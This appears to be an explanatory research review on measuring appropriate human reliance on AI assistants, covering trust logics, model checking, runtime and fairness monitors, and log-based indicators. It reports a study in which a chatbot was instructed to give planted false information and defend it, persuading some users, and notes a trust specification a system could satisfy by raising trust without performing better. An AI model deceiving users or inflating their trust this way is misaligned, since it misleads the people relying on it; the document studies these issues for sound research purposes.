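□(ψ → P≥q(◇ B≥1(User: ψ)))

Here ψ is a fact that stays true once it is true. The formula means that whenever ψ holds, the user will, with probability at least *q*, eventually become certain of it, where certainty is a belief of exactly 1. A developer could check whether a pharmacist with a quick copy of the assistant would ever find out that it isn't a thorough copy. To be certain, the pharmacist would have to see the assistant do something that a thorough copy never could. This check is useful, but it answers a different question, because a user deciding whether to follow advice is rarely certain of anything.

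### Tools for this logic and others

In 2019, Huang and colleagues called a model checker for PRTL* a natural next step and recommended starting with the bounded fragment. Nobody appears to have published such a model checker since.

A developer with a simple model can check such formulas with an existing probabilistic model checker such as PRISM. In the confidence display example, the developer can calculate the Observer's belief for each screen in advance and label every state "likely right" or "likely wrong". These labels replace the belief operator, so PRISM can check the formulas, including those that limit error rates. This works as long as the Observer's belief can take only a manageable number of values.

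Some other trust logics already have working tools. Nagat Drawel, a computer scientist at Concordia University, and several co-authors developed two, TCTL and TCTLc. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. For each state, the model lists the states compatible with one agent's trust in another. In TCTL, user *i* trusts assistant *j* to bring about φ, given ψ, if ψ is true now and φ is true in all the compatible states other than the present one. A program translates such formulas into an ordinary temporal logic, and an existing model checker, NuSMV, checks the result. Drawel, Bentahar and Qu developed another logic that includes degrees of trust, wrote a new checking algorithm for it and tested it on a health-care scenario.

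Akintunde and colleagues object that TCTL and TCTLc take the trust relations as given. This is a serious limitation for checking reliance, because the developer would have to specify in advance which pharmacists trust the assistant on which questions, and that is much of what the developer wants to find out.

Their own proposal is "actual trust", in which one agent trusts another with a task if it can verify that the other has the ability and knowledge to complete it and intends to do so. Their example is a delivery vehicle that has made every past delivery but now has a low battery. Likewise, an assistant with an excellent record might have just lost its connection to the handbook. However, actual trust concerns what the trustee can ensure, and it doesn't use probabilities. An assistant that is right 95% of the time can't ensure a right answer, so on a strict reading nobody could trust it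 with a question.

Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, makes a broader criticism. People's trust should change with experience, so a proof that it always stays above some level may be a proof that users fail to learn. The paper sketches a logic in which a typical requirement is:

□(the user takes in new evidence → ◇ the user's trust adapts appropriately)

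The criticism applies to models with fixed trust relations more than to PRTL*, in which beliefs change by Bayes' rule. In the sketched formula, "eventually" sets no deadline, so no record of use could show a breach. The formula also doesn't define "appropriately", so the developer must supply an update rule and a set of criteria for it. Salehi Fathabadi proposes the logic without implementing it, and notes that tools such as PRISM would need to be extended to support it.

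### A car that plans around its driver's trust

None of these logics supplies the facts about users that a model needs. One group, which includes Kwiatkowska, took them from an experiment. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an automated car chooses a route through a small town. It may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and the driver can take over at any time.

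The model represents the driver's trust as a number from 1 to 7. This number affects whether the driver takes over, and it changes with what the driver does and how well the car performs. The car can't observe the number, so it keeps a probability for each level and updates these after every incident. This model therefore describes the machine's beliefs about the user's trust, whereas the formulas above describe the user's or the Observer's beliefs about the advice.

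The researchers took the rules for how trust changes and when drivers take over from an earlier online study with 100 people. They then specified a trip. The car must visit intersections G, J and L in that order, the driver's trust must never fall to the lowest level, and on arrival at L the probability that trust is 6 or 7 must be at least 0.5. They wrote this as follows, with U for "until":

(not low trust) U ◇(G and ◇(J and ◇(L and high trust)))

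Like the Observer's beliefs, the car's can take infinitely many values, so Yu and colleagues approximate the best achievable probability of meeting the specification. Their algorithm calculates upper and lower bounds on that probability, and they set it to stop when the bounds were within 0.01 of each other. They could do this partly because the specification can be satisfied by a finite trip and so needs no open-ended "always". A similar approximation might make longer reliance models manageable, though the answer would be inexact.

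For two such trips, the best probabilities were about 84% and 73%. The researchers then tested the planned routes on 21 people in a driving simulator, who reported their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. The first trip met the specification for 18 people (86%) and the second for 17 (81%). Across both trips, Yu and colleagues report a success rate of 85% and average trust of 4.60 for the planned routes, compared with 77.5% and 4.39 for the shortest routes.

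These results are encouraging but weak. With 21 people, a result of 86% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 64% and 97%, so it hardly tests the prediction of 84%. The comparison between routes is also small. The reported percentages would fit 34 and 31 successes out of 40, a difference of three trips. (The individual results give 35 out of 42, or 83%, for the planned routes.)

The specification itself is a bigger problem for appropriate reliance, because it requires high trust whether or not the car's driving justifies it. A car that handles pedestrians badly could raise its driver's trust by choosing roads without pedestrians, even though it drives no better. The driver would then be more likely to over-rely on it when a pedestrian did appear. A specification for an assistant should instead compare the user's trust with the assistant's accuracy, as the overtrust formula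 with the Observer does.

### From one group of users to another

Yu and colleagues noticed that drivers' trust changed in different ways and left this for future research. Such differences can make a model of the average user misleading.

Take the pharmacist who follows advice when at least 80% sure that it is right. If *p* is the pharmacist's estimate of the chance that the assistant is thorough, the figures in the earlier example give:

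belief that the advice is right = 0.70 + 0.20 × *p*

At *p* = 0.6 the belief is 0.82, so the model predicts that the pharmacist follows all the advice. Suppose instead that half the pharmacists have *p* = 0.4 and the other half have *p* = 0.8. The average is still 0.6, but the beliefs are 0.78 and 0.86, so half follow all the advice and half follow none of it. A developer who checked only the average pharmacist would miss all the under-reliance.

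Updating the assistant causes another error in the model. Suppose an update raises the accuracy of answers from memory from 70% to 90%. If the developer changes this figure in the model, the modelled pharmacist's belief immediately rises from 0.82 to about 0.92, because all agents in PRTL* share such probabilities. Real pharmacists who haven't tried the new version would still have their old opinion of the assistant. The developer can measure the new version's accuracy before release, but users form their opinions of it only as they use it. The simulator results don't help here, because the assistant wasn't updated while the drivers were using it.

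Experiments with assistants also suggest that fitted user models would transfer badly. In the study by Jones and colleagues, similar groups of students followed an assistant with a perfect record much more often than one that had always been wrong. A model fitted to one group would have mispredicted how often the other followed its assistant, unless the model included how people learn from feedback.

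A developer has to assume something about the assistant's users, because almost every assistant would fail if the clauses had to hold for every possible user. A user who follows all advice breaks the first clause as soon as the assistant gives advice that is probably wrong, and a user who follows none breaks the second. A reasonable compromise is to check a range of users, such as those with thresholds between 60% and 90%, and report which users break a clause, though the range also has to come from data.

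### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

Even with a good model and a working checker, the formula may not express what the developer meant. The specification for the car is an example. Its authors wanted the driver's trust to stay above the lowest level throughout the trip, but the formula doesn't require this. "A until B" is true immediately if B is already true. Here B is "eventually G, then J, then L with high trust", which is true from the start of any trip that will end successfully. The condition on low trust therefore has no effect. The printed definition of "low trust" can't be satisfied either, because it requires a probability greater than 1. One way to express the intended condition is to repeat it for each stage:

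(not low) U (G and ((not low) U (J and ((not low) U (L and high)))))

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found in *STL* that such mistakes are hard to see. They showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, with rules for one team's movements written in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical measurements to the usual operators. Participants had to say whether the rules were valid (every plan that obeyed them would win), allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan.

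Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three options would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards that answer. They accepted valid specifications more often than not, but did the same with specifications that allowed a losing plan. Approving a specification that permits failure is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

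The participants had only a short introduction to an unfamiliar game, so the 45% can't be applied directly to a developer who has worked on a requirement for weeks. The tendency to approve may be more general, since Siu and colleagues saw signs of it when they reanalysed an earlier study of students and researchers who already knew temporal logic. They also searched for papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable. None of the 25 relevant papers had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

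One of their suggestions is to show people example runs alongside the formula. For a reliance requirement, the examples could be imaginary users whose reliance the developer already knows how to judge, such as one who never takes advice and one who confidently accepts all of it. Both users satisfy the formula □(relies → B≥q(User: the advice is right)), though neither relies on the advice appropriately, so either example would have revealed the formula's flaw.

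## Can a monitor measure appropriate reliance while an assistant is in use?

A runtime monitor needs only a log of what users did, whereas model checking needs a model of the user, which is hard to obtain. Real logs are rarely complete, but suppose for now that for every question the log contains the user's initial answer, the advice, the user's final answer and, some time later, the correct answer. The conclusions we can draw from such a log depend on whether the requirement is about single events or rates.

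### Rules about single events

A pharmacy might require that nobody accept a high-stakes answer from the assistant before opening the source that the answer cites. In temporal logic, the rule is:

□(accepts high-stakes answer → ◆ opened source)

The filled diamond, ◆, means "now or at some earlier step". Logics with such operators are called past-time logics. The rule depends only on what has already happened, so a monitor can check it as soon as the pharmacist accepts an answer. However long the conversation gets, the monitor has to store only whether the pharmacist has opened the source. Rules about the future need more bookkeeping. Alamdari and colleagues' monitor rewrites its formula after every step so that the formula describes what must still happen.

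TemporalGuard, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies past-time rules to conversations with language models. It treats the conversation as a trace (*SoK*). According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a related system for AI agents, TemporalGuard enforces its rules on the conversation up to the current moment. A developer may not have to write the formula. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (2024), Cohen and Peled had a language model translate English rules into past-time logic and then write the monitors. A developer should still test the resulting monitor on example conversations.

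One such example would reveal a flaw in the formula above. A pharmacist opens the source for an answer about warfarin, then accepts an answer about another drug without checking it. The formula is still true, because the pharmacist opened a source earlier. The rule has to begin "for every answer *a*" to match each answer with its own source, and that requires a first-order temporal logic. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, which checks logs against a logic of this kind that also allows time limits, such as "within the previous ten minutes".

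*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers similar rules for AI agents, such as requiring approval for a specific object before any irreversible action on it. It warns that the more detailed rules depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to. The trace could also mislead without an attacker, since a hurried pharmacist could click on every source without reading any of them.

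A monitor can check event rules immediately and get a definite result without knowing the correct answer. But these rules test how people use an assistant, not whether they rely on it appropriately. A pharmacist who opens every source passes, whether they then follow all the advice or reject all of it.

### Rates

The requirement for the pharmacist's assistant is an RSR of at least 0.90 and an RAIR of at least 0.80. No single decision can break these limits, because a pharmacist who accepts one wrong answer may still reject the next nine. Ordinary temporal logic can't express the limits because it has no way to count decisions. Some extensions of first-order temporal logic can count them, so a monitor could use one to report that the user in the 1,000-decision example kept exactly 60 of 100 right answers when the assistant's advice was wrong.

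That figure describes the past, but a developer usually wants to know how likely the user is to keep a right answer next time. The record alone doesn't settle this, because someone whose true probability was 0.5 would keep 60 or more right answers out of 100 about 3% of the time. Estimating the probability requires statistical calculations that the simple state machines behind traditional monitors cannot do, as Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*.

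### Monitors for fair lending

Henzinger and colleagues designed monitors that estimate such probabilities while a system is running. They wanted to check whether software that makes decisions about people, such as a bank's lending software, treats two groups alike. The monitor uses one long sequence of events, in which applicants from group A or B arrive, the bank grants or refuses each loan, and borrowers repay or default. It has no access to the software's inner workings.

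The specifications are arithmetic expressions built from probabilities. Demographic parity, for example, is the difference between the two groups' chances of getting a loan. Equal opportunity compares only those applicants who would repay:

P(loan | group A, would repay) − P(loan | group B, would repay)

After each event, the monitor outputs an interval for the value of the expression, such as 0.05 to 0.15, and a confidence level, such as 95%. A developer can compare this interval with a limit. The requirement holds if every value in the interval meets the limit, fails if none does, and is undecided if only some do.

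RAIR and RSR have the same form as the two terms in equal opportunity:

RAIR = P(final answer right | initial answer wrong, advice right)

RSR = P(final answer right | initial answer right, advice wrong)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the probability that a user whose initial answer is right keeps it after receiving wrong advice. The research on fairness monitors doesn't discuss reliance, so using them to measure RSR is an extrapolation that still needs testing. The monitor would need only two counters, one for cases in which the initial answer was right and the advice was wrong, and one for those in which the user kept the right answer. It couldn't classify a decision until the correct answer was known.

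For yes/no questions, the resemblance goes further. Among disagreements,

RAIR + RSR − 1 = P(switch | advice right) − P(switch | advice wrong)

Like equal opportunity, this is a difference between two conditional probabilities, but it compares right and wrong advice instead of two groups. The difference is 0 for a fair bank, 1 for an ideal user, and 0.30 for the user in the example.

### How many decisions a verdict takes

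In the simplest case, the user has the same chance of keeping a right answer in every relevant case, whatever happened before. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives a margin of error for any number of relevant cases, *n*. At 95% confidence it is:

margin = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36 / √n

The RAIR of 0.70 comes from 250 relevant cases, so its margin is 0.086 and its interval runs from 0.614 to 0.786. The RSR of 0.60 comes from 100 relevant cases, so its margin is 0.136 and its interval runs from 0.464 to 0.736. Both intervals lie below the limits for the pharmacist's assistant, so the monitor can report that this user fails. A weaker requirement, "RSR at least 0.5", remains undecided after 1,000 decisions.

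The monitor can also confirm that the user has some ability to tell good advice from bad. If each rate has a 97.5% confidence interval, the chance that either interval misses the true value is at most 5%. The difference between the rates is then 0.30 ± 0.24, which excludes 0, the value for a user with no such ability.

The monitor needs about 738 relevant cases to reduce the margin for RSR to 0.05. In the example, 10% of decisions are relevant, so the monitor would need 7,380 decisions. If the assistant were wrong so rarely that only 1% of decisions were relevant, the monitor would need 73,800. A pharmacist who asks 20 questions a day, 250 days a year, would take about a year and a half to make 7,380 decisions and about 15 years to make 73,800.

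Over-reliance therefore becomes harder to measure as assistants improve, but under-reliance does not, because measuring RAIR doesn't require wrong advice. If the user is wrong 30% of the time and the assistant almost never is, nearly 30% of decisions count towards RAIR, and about 2,500 decisions are enough for the same margin. A developer who tracks both rates would get a precise figure for under-reliance long before one for over-reliance, and might be tempted to fix only under-reliance.

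Better statistical methods can reduce these numbers. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any true rate and any number of cases. The usual normal approximation, which gave the narrower interval of 0.50 to 0.70 for this user's RSR earlier, needs only about 369 relevant cases for a margin of 0.05 when the true RSR is 0.60. But its 95% confidence level is only approximate, and collecting the cases would still take about half of the 15 years, which is too long to wait for a result.

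Experimenters solve this problem by planting wrong advice, but a developer can't responsibly do that in a working pharmacy. Another option is to monitor harm (right answers that users give up for wrong ones), which the second candidate requirement limits to 2% of all decisions. Every decision counts towards this rate, so the number of usable cases doesn't shrink as the assistant improves. In the example, the user's harm rate was 4%, or 40 of 1,000 decisions. Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 is too wide to show whether this rate exceeds the limit, but an exact calculation for this kind of data gives an interval of about 2.9% to 5.4%, which is entirely above it. However, a monitor for harm can't detect under-reliance.

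### Checking after every decision

The margins given so far are valid if the developer fixes the number of relevant cases in advance and checks the result once. A monitor updates its interval after every decision, and each update is another chance for the interval to miss the true value.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. A monitor is *pointwise sound* if, at any given moment, its interval contains the true value with probability at least 95%. It is *uniformly sound* if, with probability at least 95%, its interval contains the true value at every moment, including all future ones. They prove that a monitor can have the first guarantee without the second. For example, a monitor that uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the bias of a fair coin is pointwise sound, but if it runs forever, it is certain to output a wrong interval at some point. A developer who withdrew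 an assistant the first time such a monitor reported a failure could withdraw one that had not failed.

Uniform soundness requires wider intervals. With the formula that Henzinger and colleagues give for it, the verdicts on the user in the example become less definite:

| Requirement | Interval for a single look | Verdict | Interval for continuous monitoring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR at least 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.79 | fails | 0.52 to 0.88 | undecided |
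| RSR at least 0.90 | 0.46 to 0.74 | fails | 0.32 to 0.88 | fails |
| RSR at least 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.74 | undecided | 0.32 to 0.88 | undecided |

By the same formula, a margin of 0.05 takes about 3,570 relevant cases, nearly five times as many as for a single look. A developer who doesn't need to react immediately can avoid most of the extra cases by scheduling a few looks in advance. With four planned looks and an error probability of 1.25% for each, about 1,015 relevant cases are enough to reach a margin of 0.05 at the last look.

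### When part of the system is hidden

These calculations assume that nothing outside the log affects the user's next decision. But a pharmacist may accept more advice when the shop is busy, so wrong acceptances may come in clusters. A hundred relevant cases from a few busy days are therefore weaker evidence about the long run than a hundred spread over a year.

Henzinger and colleagues have a second type of monitor for systems with hidden states, but it requires stronger assumptions. The probabilities that govern the system must not change, and the system must already have settled into its long-run pattern. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) argues that the second assumption is reasonable for a system that has been running long enough. The monitor also needs an upper bound on the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps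 pass before the system's starting state has little effect on its current state.

The researchers tested this monitor on a simulated bank with 171 states, many of them hidden. The monitor could see each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score. Their bound on the mixing time was about 170,590 steps. After around 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly converged on the true value, but the guaranteed interval still covered every possible value, from −1 to 1.

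They calculated that reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for a simple difference between the groups, namely how often an applicant is from group A and gets a loan, minus the same figure for group B. Demographic parity would take about a trillion. A service that recorded a million decisions a day would need about 2,700 years to collect that many. Demographic parity takes more observations because each of its terms is a conditional probability, which the monitor calculates by dividing one uncertain estimate by another. RAIR and RSR are also conditional probabilities.

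The intervals are wide largely because the bound on the mixing time is loose. In a second simulation, the researchers knew that the true mixing time was at most 7.45 steps, while the general method gave a bound of about 205. Using the tighter bound made the intervals much narrower. But nobody has a comparable figure for how quickly a pharmacist's mood or workload changes, so a developer would have to guess, and the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that guess.

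The monitors need little computing power, so that isn't the obstacle. On the simulated bank, the monitor typically updated its interval in less than a twentieth of a millisecond. The monitors for fully visible systems were similarly fast and needed to store between 15 and 46 numbers.

### When users and assistants change

Reliance also changes over time as users learn from experience, developers update their models, and people start asking different questions. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) study monitoring under change using a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin may change between tosses, and show that no monitor works for every kind of change.

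For RSR, each relevant case is a toss, and heads means that the user keeps the right answer. How much a monitor has to assume depends on what the developer wants to know:

| Quantity | Assumptions about change |
|---|---|
| Share of right answers kept so far | none, because the monitor can count them |
| User's average probability of keeping a right answer over the same period | none, but the estimate has a margin of error |
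| User's probability of keeping a right answer now | a rule for how the probability changes |
| Share of right answers kept in the long run | a restriction on how the probability can change |

The average in the second row has the same margin as before, because a version of Hoeffding's inequality still applies when the probability varies from case to case. However, the average may be a poor estimate of the current probability.

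Cano and colleagues use two coins to prove that the last row is impossible without assumptions. One coin always lands tails. The other lands tails until some toss and heads from then on. Nobody can tell the coins apart before the change, although the long-run share of heads is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Similarly, a user who has kept every right answer for a year might start accepting everything tomorrow, and nobody can rule this out from a log.

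Monitoring is possible if there are restrictions on how the coin can change. If the coin never changes, a monitor can estimate all four quantities. Cano and colleagues also survey solutions for coins that change according to a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and for coins whose bias changes by additive steps.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes one additive method. Its monitor estimates the current gap in average credit score between two groups while the bank's own decisions keep changing the scores. The monitor uses a "change function" that gives the effect of each event. For example, if a repayment raises the borrower's score by one point, it raises the average of a group of *N* people by 1/*N*.

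For reliance, the change function would have to be a rule such as "each time users learn that the advice was wrong, their chance of rejecting wrong advice rises by two percentage points". Users' habits don't change by a written formula, as a credit score does. The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that feedback changes how people rely on an assistant, but it doesn't provide such a rule. People probably also differ too much for one rule to fit everyone.

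Without a change function, a developer can restrict the average to recent data. Suppose a user has an RSR of 0.90 over 500 relevant cases. An update then makes the assistant's wrong answers more persuasive, and the user's RSR falls to 0.50. The average over the whole log would typically take 167 relevant cases after the update to fall below 0.80. An average over the latest 100 relevant cases would take only about 25, but its margin of 0.136 is too wide to distinguish 0.80 from 0.90 reliably.

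Since developers know when they update a model, they can also restart the count with each new version. But if a new version comes out every two months, a pharmacist who asks 20 questions a day will ask each one only about 800 questions. If 10% of these are relevant, the margin for RSR is 0.15. If only 1% are, there are eight cases and the margin is 0.48, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Monitoring one user of a very accurate assistant would therefore never produce a useful verdict on RSR before the next update.

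### One user or many

A developer can collect data much faster by combining the logs of many users. A thousand pharmacists would produce about 8,000 relevant cases in two months, even if only 1% of their decisions were relevant. But the combined data would measure the reliance of the group as a whole, which may differ from that of every pharmacist in it.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If somebody picks a coin at random before every toss, half of the tosses will come up heads in the long run. If they pick a coin once and keep it, the expected share of heads is still one half, but the long-run share will be either 90% or 10%. A user is more like the coin that is picked once. An RSR of 0.60 could mean that every pharmacist keeps 60% of their right answers when the advice is wrong,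 or that half of them keep all of their right answers and the other half keep only 20%. In the second case, only the pharmacists who keep 20% need help.

Combined logs can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a developer collects 74 relevant cases from each of ten pharmacists, drawn at random from that divided population. If all 740 cases were independent, the estimate would have a margin of 0.05. But there is a 17% chance that at least seven of the ten pharmacists usually give way, which would make the estimate about 0.44 or lower instead of 0.60. Taking one relevant case from each of 738 randomly chosen pharmacists avoids this problem because those cases are independent.

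The group of users being measured may also change. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work badly for people with non-native accents. If these people stop using the service, the data become even more skewed towards native speakers. Similarly, suppose half of an assistant's users have an RAIR of 0.90 and the other half, who distrust it, have an RAIR of 0.50. If the distrustful half stop using it, the combined RAIR rises from about 0.70 to 0.90, although nobody relies on the assistant more appropriately than before. A developer can detect this by following the same users over time and counting those who leave.

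Monitoring each user separately avoids the problems of averaging but produces more false verdicts. With 1,000 pharmacists and a 95% interval for each, about 50 intervals could miss the true value even if every monitor works as designed. Reducing the chance of any such error to 5% would raise the number of relevant cases needed per pharmacist from 738 to about 2,120, for a margin of 0.05. A developer could instead use the combined data to decide whether a new version has made reliance worse, and use individual figures to choose whose decisions to examine more closely.

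## What can be inferred when the user's own answer or the truth is unknown?

A monitor can estimate RSR and RAIR only from a log that contains the user's initial answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer. An ordinary chat log reliably contains only the advice. People seldom write down their own answer before asking, and many don't have one. They usually act on the advice outside the chat, for example by handing over a medicine or sending an email. The correct answer may not be known for weeks, if ever.

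### Why the missing records are hard to collect

The assistant could ask users for their own answer before each reply. But asking may itself reduce over-reliance, and it prevents users from saving effort by accepting the advice, so the results would describe people using an assistant that asks first. That is no problem if the released version will always ask. Otherwise, the developer could have the assistant ask on a random tenth of questions and compare the final answers with those on the rest. If users accept wrong advice less often when asked first, asking has changed the behaviour the developer wanted to measure.

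In a long conversation, it may be unclear what counts as the user's initial answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's influence builds up over many turns and extends to how users frame a problem and what ideas they have. Suppose someone considering a job change reads a reply that presents the choice as one between security and ambition. If the assistant asks for their opinion five turns later, they may answer in those terms, so their "own" answer already contains some of the assistant's advice.

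For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text the user adopts. One such measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. This works when the user adopts only part of the text, but it measures only how much the user relied on the assistant. Someone who checks every sentence of a good draft and someone who reads none of it may submit the same text.

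Their proposal to judge reliance by the user's goal when there is no correct answer has other problems. It defines over-reliance as relying on the assistant and missing the goal, and under-reliance as not relying on it and missing a goal that relying on it would have achieved. The first definition has the same fault as the traditional view, since some of these users would have missed the goal anyway. The second requires knowing what would have happened if the user had followed the advice, which logs don't record.

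### Withholding advice at random

A developer can learn about users' initial answers without asking for them by having the assistant withhold its advice on a random selection of questions, so that users answer those alone. Because the selection is random, these answers also show how often users would have been right alone on the other questions. The assistant must still generate the withheld advice so that the developer can see how often the user and the assistant are both wrong on the same question. The developer also needs the correct answers.

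With enough questions of both kinds, the user in the 1,000-decision example would produce these figures:

| Advice | Questions per 1,000 | User right when advice is withheld | User right when advice is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 850 | 600 | 775 |
| wrong | 150 | 100 | 60 |

These figures don't determine RSR exactly, but they limit it to between 0.10 and 0.60. When the advice is wrong, the user would be right alone in 100 cases and wrong alone in 50. After seeing the wrong advice, the user is right in 60 of these 150 cases. If the user would have been right alone in all 60, RSR is 60/100, or 0.60. But if the wrong advice prompted the user to find the right answer in all 50 cases they would have got wrong alone, they kept only 10 of their 100 right answers, and RSR is 0.10.

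The same reasoning limits RAIR. When the advice is right, the user would be right alone in 600 cases and wrong alone in 250. After seeing it, the user is right in 775. If the user kept all 600 right answers, the advice corrected 175 of the 250 wrong ones, and RAIR is 0.70. If right advice somehow misled the user in 75 cases, it must have corrected all 250, and RAIR is 1. The full result is:

0.10 ≤ RSR ≤ 0.60 and 0.70 ≤ RAIR ≤ 1

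These ranges are wide, but they are enough to check part of the requirement for the pharmacist's assistant. RSR can't be 0.90 or more, so this user fails the requirement. The user also breaks the 2% limit on harm, because they lose at least 40 right answers per 1,000 decisions, or 4%, to wrong advice. The ranges don't show whether RAIR reaches 0.80.

Two assumptions turn the ranges into exact values. If wrong advice never corrects a user, RSR is 0.60, and if right advice never misleads one, RAIR is 0.70. The assumption about right advice is fairly safe for yes/no questions, since a user who already has the right answer has little reason to change it when the assistant agrees. The assumption about wrong advice is riskier with a language model, because a reply with a wrong conclusion may include a fact that leads the user to the right one. If that happened in ten of the 50 cases, RSR would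 be 0.50. Any error from this assumption therefore overstates how well users resist wrong advice.

If the assistant doesn't generate the withheld advice, the developer learns only that the user is right without advice 70% of the time. The number of cases in which the user would be right and the advice wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 150 per 1,000, and RSR could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Withholding advice also leads to more mistakes. The user in the example is right 83.5% of the time with advice and 70% without it, so withholding advice on 1,000 questions adds about 135 mistakes. Some users will ask a different assistant, so their answers won't show what they would have said alone. The method also gives only averages, so it can't identify the decisions in which a user over-relied.

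### Mouse movements and keystrokes

Another approach is to look for signs of over-reliance in how people work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recruited 77 people from two universities and recorded their mouse and keyboard activity while they used a GPT-4 chatbot that gave them false information.

Participants had 15 minutes for each task. In a quiz, they ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers gave the chatbot a wrong ranking for each quiz, 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and told it to defend them if anyone objected.

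For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the participant's work. For the quiz, it was how much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it. As in the method above, participants also answered without advice, but each answer was about a different scenario. The researchers therefore adjusted the scoring after a pilot study to make the two scenarios about equally difficult.

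A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut these into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to represent each window as a list of 64 numbers. An algorithm then grouped similar windows into 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 clusters whose over-reliance scores were similar in the training and test data. In 18 of these, the scores were significantly higher or lower than in the remaining data. From the clusters they described five patterns:

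| Behaviour | Task | People with high over-reliance | People with low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | trip | copied and pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | copied and pasted 1–3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task | summary, trip | did not show this pattern | scrolled through the task carefully at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | quiz | went back to the chatbot for each item | read the reply, then ranked several items without going back |
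| Editing | summary | scrolled quickly to prominent places and pasted long passages | placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words |
| Hesitating | quiz | paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | did not show this pattern |

The paper reports no standardised effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how strongly copying, for example, predicts the number of remaining errors. The clearest contrast is between 5–6 and 1–3 copies a minute. The groups are small, with only nine people showing the hesitation pattern. Some counts are also inconsistent, with the copying pattern covering 32 people in one place and 36 in another.

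The hesitation pattern is the most surprising, because these participants questioned the advice. One asked the chatbot, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another wrote that the chatbot had talked them out of their disagreement. They raised their doubts only with the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its mistakes. A monitor that treated every challenge as a sign of careful use would have classified these participants as careful users.

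### Why these patterns don't make a detector

Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. They used their test data to choose which clusters to keep, so they had no fresh data to test the patterns on. There is also less evidence than the number of windows suggests. A new window starts every second, so a 60-second window shares 59 seconds with the next one, and all of a participant's windows from one task carry the same score. Because that score describes the finished work, it can't show whether the participant was over-relying during a particular minute.

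The behaviours have other explanations too. Liu and colleagues mention time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise, any of which could make someone copy quickly. Most of the patterns also come from a single task, and frequent copying might mean something different in programming, where people can paste code and then test it.

The chatbot in the experiment was also unusually unreliable. Copying whole paragraphs from it was a mistake, but might be sensible with an accurate assistant. For the summary and the trip, the score counts only the errors that remain, so someone who ignored the chatbot could get the best possible score. The patterns may therefore identify people who rely heavily on an assistant, whether or not they should.

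Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms if over-reliance were rare. The user in the 1,000-decision example gave up a right answer for wrong advice 40 times. A detector that flags 80% of these cases and 20% of all others would flag 32 of the 40 and 192 of the other 960, so only one flag in seven would be correct. That might be accurate enough for a gentle reminder to check a source, but it wouldn't justify a report that a particular pharmacist over-relies.

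### What large studies of real use can count

Several studies have looked for similar signs in real conversations, where the researchers don't know which advice was wrong. Anthropic (2026), which makes the assistant Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations for its *AI Fluency Index*. A language model judged which of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, each conversation showed. Users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and to question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points) in the 12.3% of conversations that produced code, a document or something similar.

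This could be over-reliance on polished work, but Anthropic notes that users may have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague. The company validated the results by comparing them across days and languages, and most behaviours varied little. The classifications were therefore consistent, but they would also be consistent if the classifier made the same mistake every day.

Biswas and Lin found that chat logs contain so little evidence of checking partly because few replies include links for users to click. In their data, 31.9% of the qualifying replies attributed information to a source, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A log of users' clicks would therefore usually have nothing to record.

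In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more serious forms of uncritical acceptance in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on several scales, including the conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs and how far the user handed over personal decisions.

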